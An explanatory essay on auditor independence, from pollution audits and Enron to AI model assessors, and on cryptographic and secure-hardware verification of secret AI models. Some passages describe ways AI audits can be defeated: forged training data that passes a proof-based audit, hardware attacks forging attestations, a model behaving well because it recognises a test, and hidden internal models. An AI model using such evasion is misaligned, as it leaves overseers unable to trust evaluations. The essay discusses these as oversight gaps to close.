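Suppose an audit firm makes $1,000 a year from a client it hopes to keep for ten years. If an honest bad report has a 50% chance of driving the client away, honesty costs the firm $5,000 on average. If the firm would lose $50,000 of business when a regulator caught it lying, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 10%. An auditor the client can't dismiss loses nothing by reporting honestly, so even a small chance of getting caught should be enough to keep it honest, unless the client offers a bribe.

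### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this with a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and sends the results to the state regulator.

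The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and an audit firm couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

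The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. The ordinary system continued at 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
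- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the ordinary system. Their dust readings differed greatly from the auditors'.

| Dust level under the ordinary system | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
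| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

Auditors seem to have made up readings that passed without looking suspiciously good. If plants had been aiming just under the limit to save money, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

Across all pollutants, the engineers found 56% of readings within the limits, while auditors reported nearly 85%, so the regulator learned of only about a third of the violations. The four changes cut false passes by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to around five. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firms reported more violations at the plants that couldn't choose them. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme.

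About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the way the regulator punished plants, threatening closure or cutting off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

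The pollution result is less certain than the honesty result because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated effect.

The trial was too small to test the four changes separately. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at once, so something else could have caused the jump. The changes probably also depend on one another. Higher pay would mostly give dishonest auditors more money if nobody re-measured the pollution, and even with re-measurement, plants could still look for a lenient auditor unless auditors were assigned at random.

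Two years may also be too short to see auditors and engineers start colluding. Around 30% of plants in each group filed no audit, despite the threat of closure, so better auditors could not help check them. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

### Who pays for credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, but investors used to pay. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match, mainly for bonds likely to earn it larger fees.

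More recent comparisons support the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who found that an issuer-paid rating agency and an investor-paid one disagreed more about a company when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who found that one agency's staff who monitored complex debt products after the initial rating were more accurate than the more business-oriented staff who rated them first. An agency can therefore get better judgments by keeping some of its staff away from the client, even if the client still pays.

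Unlike the Gujarat trial, these studies didn't assign the payer at random, so they can't rule out other explanations. The US commission on the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models and a fall in house prices also contributed to those downgrades, so changing who paid for the ratings wouldn't have prevented all of them.

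Having investors pay for ratings also creates problems. Once a rating is public, investors who didn't pay can use it too, so the agency may struggle to cover its costs. Investors who already own a bond may also want a generous rating.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen's auditors had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron. Enron went bankrupt that December.

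Andersen had better access to Enron than most AI assessors have to the models they assess. It saw enough to worry about the accounts, but it had too much to lose by confronting the company.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register auditors, inspect their work and fine them. The board's budget came mainly from fees on listed companies. The act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of outside directors must now make the choice. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator argued for forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

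The board's inspections seem to have improved audits. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the US, some in countries that wouldn't let the inspectors in. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weak financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than Gujarat's, but it concerns the kind of complicated judgments AI assessors have to make.

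Inspections are only useful if auditors can't find out which audits will be inspected. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed and revised their work on some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

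The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The employees who did this work represented the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In an internal survey that year, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

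The aircraft had new flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

Delegation was only one of the causes. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and they might have deceived an independent reviewer too. Delegation is also useful because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than most outsiders, and the FAA can't easily hire enough people with the same knowledge.

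A 2020 law gave the FAA more control over who does this work and banned managers from interfering with it. But in 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions, which makes the ban hard to enforce.

### Independence when access matters more than money

Few organizations can assess the most advanced AI models, and they all need developers to give them access. An assessor that wants to be invited back might soften its criticism without being asked, and readers would never see the harsher version. The assessor METR has some protection from this pressure because it works with several developers.

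People also move between developers and assessors. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organizations, has a standard called AEF-1 on the conditions for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone who left the developer last week, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

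During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". METR disclosed the talks in the same report. It was less open in its *Frontier Risk Report* about a staff member who had recently left OpenAI, one of the four companies covered. Bak-Coleman notes that the report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

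Scientific journals commonly ask about recent ties as well as current ones, and *PNAS* asks about the previous four years. AI assessors could easily do the same. Banning people from moving between assessing and developing AI would be a mistake, since developers employ many of the people who understand these systems. A ban on discussing jobs during an assessment, like the one California will impose on registered auditors, would be much less restrictive.

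Ties to a competitor can bias an assessor against the company it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow Goodfire to assess OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two US heart associations handle similar conflicts by letting experts with ties to a competing drug maker discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations.

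Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to the ordinary system in Gujarat. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which makes the arrangement look more like a second-party audit.

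Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. It says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and that their funding should come from a shared pool or from governments, but neither source exists yet. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has built so much of its work around Claude that it would probably rather not find serious faults in it.

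### The dispute over METR

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but Gyges argues that it still isn't independent enough to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Part of Gyges's argument is that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

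The second complaint is about METR's funding. Gyges says that the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR received $10 million from a program that Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would end up at METR but admits to having no proof.

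METR also uses the companies' models for free, with tokens that Gyges estimates are worth millions of dollars. An assessor needs to run a model to test it, so free access for that purpose is no more a sign of bias than an accountant's free access to a client's ledger. But METR uses the tokens for research and engineering too, which is more like a subsidy. It could solve this by publishing the tokens' market value and paying for those it uses for anything other than assessments.

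Gyges's third objection is that METR has only about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. METR also has little money by industry standards. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for around $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. It can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. This rule doesn't cover investors in those companies, so the link that Gyges describes could comply with it.

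METR's published work doesn't look like that of a captured auditor. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence on automated research and how the company described its own speedup, whereas Andersen's partners kept similar doubts about Enron private. But METR agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk of catastrophe was low, which may well be correct. Nobody has independently repeated METR's work inside Anthropic, as engineers repeated the auditors' work in Gujarat, so outsiders can't tell whether METR's judgments lean in Anthropic's favor.

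METR's publications show that it has some meaningful independence, despite the claim that it has none. Gyges's suggestion that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest is still a good one, and it would be cheap.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | How it should help | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A public body assigns the auditor | The company can't choose a lenient one | Randomized trial in Gujarat, as part of a package |
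| A levy on the industry pays for audits | The auditor's income doesn't depend on the client | The Gujarat package used central payment, but from research funds |
| Licensing | A dishonest auditor can lose its business | Failed on its own in Gujarat; seems to work better with inspections |
| Rotation | The auditor has less future work to protect | Mixed |
| Auditor liability | A careless auditor pays for the harm | Some, from company accounts |
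| Insurers require audits | Whoever wants the audit loses money if it misses a danger | A good study of fuel tanks, but little on rare disasters |

The evidence is strongest for assigning auditors, but only in combination with central payment and re-measurement. A levy on developers could fund all three. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $50 million a year from a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, ten times what METR wanted for one line of work. But developers shouldn't be able to choose who receives their levy. Before the financial crisis, US banks could influence which regulator supervised them by choosing their type of charter, and Washington Mutual supplied more than a tenth of its regulator's income. The regulator was notoriously lenient with the bank, which failed in 2008.

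Licensing auditors can make matters worse if nobody checks them, because a license makes a lenient report look official. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of AI assessment could do more to protect companies than people.

The evidence on rotation is most encouraging for terms with a fixed end. Italian companies could appoint an auditor for three years and renew the appointment twice before they had to change auditors. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) found that audits were better in the last three years, when the auditor could no longer be reappointed. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't keep auditors honest, perhaps because they could still earn a reputation for leniency among other plants. AI assessors also need time to learn a company's systems, so a single term of several years would make more sense than changing assessors every year.

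Liability makes auditors more careful in at least one setting. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) found that US auditors were stricter with the accounts companies published when they first sold shares to the public than with the same companies' later accounts, over which investors find it harder to sue auditors. But the risk of being sued over Enron's accounts didn't stop Andersen from approving them. Small nonprofits like METR might also stop doing assessments if one mistake could bankrupt them.

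Insurers have a reason to want an honest audit, because they pay if something goes wrong. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied a US state that stopped paying to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks and left the owners to buy private insurance. Insurers charged more for riskier tanks, and leaks fell by more than 20%. Fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are dangerous, but an AI catastrophe might have no precedent. An insurer whose payout is capped at $1 billion also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

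AI developers could copy most of the Gujarat package. A public body could assign assessors from a qualified list, pay them from a levy, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of their checks. Paying assessors for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but as Cotra points out, there is no settled way to measure AI risk. Two honest teams could easily disagree about whether a model might escape human control, and a bonus for agreeing would reward them for guessing what the other team will write. The second team would be most useful for checking simpler facts, such as whether a safeguard was switched on or whether the first team's records are complete.

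## Cryptographic proofs about a model that stays secret

Even an assessor that the firm didn't choose may have to take the firm's word that the model under test is the one customers use. The firm could settle this by handing over the model's parameters, but it would give up its secret. Cryptography lets a firm prove certain facts about a model without showing it to anyone. In November 2026, Anthropic demonstrated such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters, though they cover much less than an audit does.

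### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The firm first has to fix which model its proofs are about. It adds a long random number to the model file and runs both through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single parameter changes the code completely, and the random number keeps outsiders from using the code to test guesses about the model. The firm then publishes the code, which is called a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commitment's two essential properties as hiding (it reveals nothing about the model) and binding (the firm can't later claim that it stood for another model).

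A zero-knowledge proof then shows that a statement about the committed model is true and reveals nothing else about the model. Such proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a firm says that multiplying tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, gives table C. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. An assessor can instead pick a list r of 1,000 random numbers and check whether

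A × (B × r) = C × r,

which takes only three million. If the assessor draws each number from two billion possible values, a wrong C will pass at most about once in two billion tries, as long as the firm couldn't predict r.

In this simple version, the assessor sees all three tables. In a zero-knowledge proof, the firm commits to the tables and masks them with further random numbers, so the assessor learns that the equation holds but not what is in A or B. The firm can generate r itself by hashing its commitments, because it can't know the hash until it has fixed the tables. It can therefore put the proof in one file that anyone can check later.

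### One audit from start to finish

An audit of whether a model refuses dangerous requests could work like this:

1. The firm publishes a commitment to the model's parameters.
2. The assessor writes new test prompts and sends them to the firm.
3. The firm runs the model and returns the answers, with proofs that the committed model produced them.
4. The assessor checks the proofs on an ordinary computer and scores the answers.
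5. After release, the firm can give customers proofs tied to the same commitment, so they know they are using the model that the assessor tested.

The firm has to commit to a model before it sees the prompts, or it can build one that passes on those prompts and fails on others. Luck and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data of the same kind, even though all the cryptography worked as intended. They had forged the training data so that a model honestly trained on it would pass the audit, and simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't expose the forgery. They also examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, in several cases because the schemes seemed to rely on public test data.

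The firm also has to see the prompts to run them, so the assessor can't safely reuse them on the firm's next model. Good biology questions are hard to replace because they can take experts weeks to write.

### Sealed processors

Secure hardware can run the same audit with less computation, and it can keep the questions secret too. The firm sends its model and the assessor sends the questions, both encrypted, to a sealed part of a processor that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor hashes the software it is about to run, runs the test, and signs the result and the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The assessor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running safety benchmarks this way while keeping both the model and the audit data private. This could satisfy testers like the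 ARC Prize Foundation, which wouldn't let Anthropic keep the foundation's prompts.

The model runs at close to its normal speed, typically less than 10% slower on recent Nvidia chips. Developers may also want this hardware for their own reasons. Anthropic has studied it as a way to protect customers' data and make its models harder to steal.

However, the assessor has to trust the chip maker. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the maker's master keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing. Someone also has to read the test software, because the signature shows only which program ran.

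The larger worry is that the audited firm usually owns the computers. The BadRAM attack, published in 2024, used about $10 of equipment to tamper with memory modules and forge the signed statements of AMD server processors. AMD issued a fix, but in 2025 the TEE.fail attack extracted keys from newer Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. Both attacks require physical access to the machine, so a firm that wants its results believed should run the test in a data center that someone else controls.

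### From small models to 400 billion parameters

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a chip maker, but for years they were far too slow for large models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to attach proofs to test results, so readers can confirm that a model with private parameters reached a stated accuracy or fairness score. The largest models in its demonstrations were small versions of the transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

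*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) covered training as well. With its system, ZKAudit, the firm first proves how it trained the hidden model. It then runs any check the two sides have agreed on and proves that it ran the check honestly on the hidden data and parameters. For example, an auditor could use this to look for copyrighted material in the training data. According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza et al., 2025), ZKAudit supported MobileNet v2 (a small image-recognition model) and a model that recommends products or posts.

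Proofs for language models took longer. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed roughly 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model.

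Anthropic released its prototype, FlashProve, that November. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Anthropic and its academic collaborators tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model whose parameters anyone can download. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. Only one earlier system had produced a proof for Maverick, and it took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

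Much of the speed comes from Maverick's design, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so the proof can skip the rest. FlashProve also proves requests in batches. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a speed of only 17 tokens a second for a single request, so a customer would wait about a minute for a proof of one full-length request.

Another new system, Sable, produces proofs for longer texts. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a proof for a 32-billion-parameter model took about a minute and a half, also on one chip.

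| System | Model size | Time to prove | Compared with running the model | Hides the parameters? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | About 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Thousands of times | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | Under 4 minutes for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 72 to 94 times | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times | No |

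The last two overheads aren't directly comparable because FlashProve's team measured against widely used software on eight chips, while Solberg measured against Sable's own software for running the model. Sable also leaks a little information about the parameters with each proof, and an outsider could work them out after about 20,000 proofs, so for now it suits models that are already public.

An overhead of 72 times is too high for proving every reply a service gives, but practical for an audit. A provider that needs 1,000 chips to serve its customers would need 72,000 more to prove every reply. An assessor might need proofs for only 30,000 prompts, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 if the model passes them all. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could generate these proofs in a little over three days, at a cost of about $230 at $3 an hour. The assessor would have to download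 about 560 gigabytes of proofs, and a computer checking 24 of them at a time would take around seven hours.

### What FlashProve leaves unproved

Those 30,000 proofs would establish less than the assessor probably wants. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of the preceding text, which may be enough for a multiple-choice question. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check the random choice that chatbots usually make among likely tokens, and that a reply someone has cut short passes as a complete one. Requests also can't exceed 1,024 tokens, which rules out the long software tasks that METR uses to measure what models can do.

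FlashProve's proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one a company would normally run. AI models use approximate decimal arithmetic, whose results can change with the chip and the workload. These proofs need exact whole numbers, so FlashProve replaces the model with a whole-number version. According to Solberg, the two versions disagreed about the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, the versions would agree throughout a 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 times if disagreements occurred at random. A company could serve customers the whole-number version, as Sable's design requires, but would lose some quality. Otherwise it needs the looser standard, which might also let through replies from a similar but cheaper model.

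Song proposes a way around this problem. The provider runs its normal model, records the intermediate results, and then proves that a random sample of the steps was correct to within ordinary rounding error. If cheating spoils half of the steps, each check has a 50% chance of missing it, so the chance that 105 checks all miss it is 1 in 2^105. So many checks are needed because a dishonest provider could retry in private until the random sample missed the spoiled steps, and Song allows for 2^64 attempts.

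At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass the sampled check. Proofs would take about 6.6 times as much work if that limit were lowered to 10%. Song's prototype took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has yet to show formally that this version keeps those parameters secret. The approach is promising, but FlashProve is much closer to handling models of the size companies sell.

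The code could also contain mistakes. Claude helped write FlashProve, and the team used Lean, a proof-checking language, to verify the main security guarantees. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the working code match. The program that generates the proofs has no formal verification. An error there shouldn't make a false proof pass, since a separate program checks the proofs, but it could leak the parameters. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

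### Questions that still need people

A perfect proof would show only that the firm carried out a particular calculation. For JPMorgan's London Whale model, a proof would have confirmed that the bank applied the wrong formula exactly as written. If an AI model recognizes a safety test and behaves well because it is being tested, a proof will confirm that the committed model gave those answers. People still have to decide whether the test measures the danger and whether the model might have recognized the test.

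Proofs about training data have the same limit. A firm could prove that it trained a model on a particular set of files, but not that it had permission to use them or that the medical records among them are accurate. ZKAudit's two example models are tiny by current standards, and proving how a frontier model was trained would take far more work than proving its replies.

Most AI products include more than the model. When Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months, a proof about the parameters would still have passed for every conversation, because the parameters hadn't changed. Song's design would also commit the provider to its hidden instructions and its rule for choosing tokens, but the first version leaves out separate filter models. An assessor has to check the settings for each group of users, preferably with access to the live system.

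Using proofs to confirm which model is running is more realistic. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a research workshop, describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, because it would tell users whether an outside evaluation still applies to the model they are getting. South and colleagues suggested that users challenge a provider to prove that its replies came from the tested model. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, challenging 300 random replies would have a 95% chance of exposing it. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add only about 7% to the provider's computing costs at FlashProve's overhead. But the provider must not know in advance which replies users will challenge, and a missing proof must count as a failure rather than a technical fault.

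Challenges can't reveal a model that no customer ever uses. AI developers run their most capable models internally before releasing them, and a developer could hide one by never making a cryptographic commitment to it. To find it, an inspector would need to compare the company's chips and electricity use with the work it has declared, and talk to the staff who run the chips.
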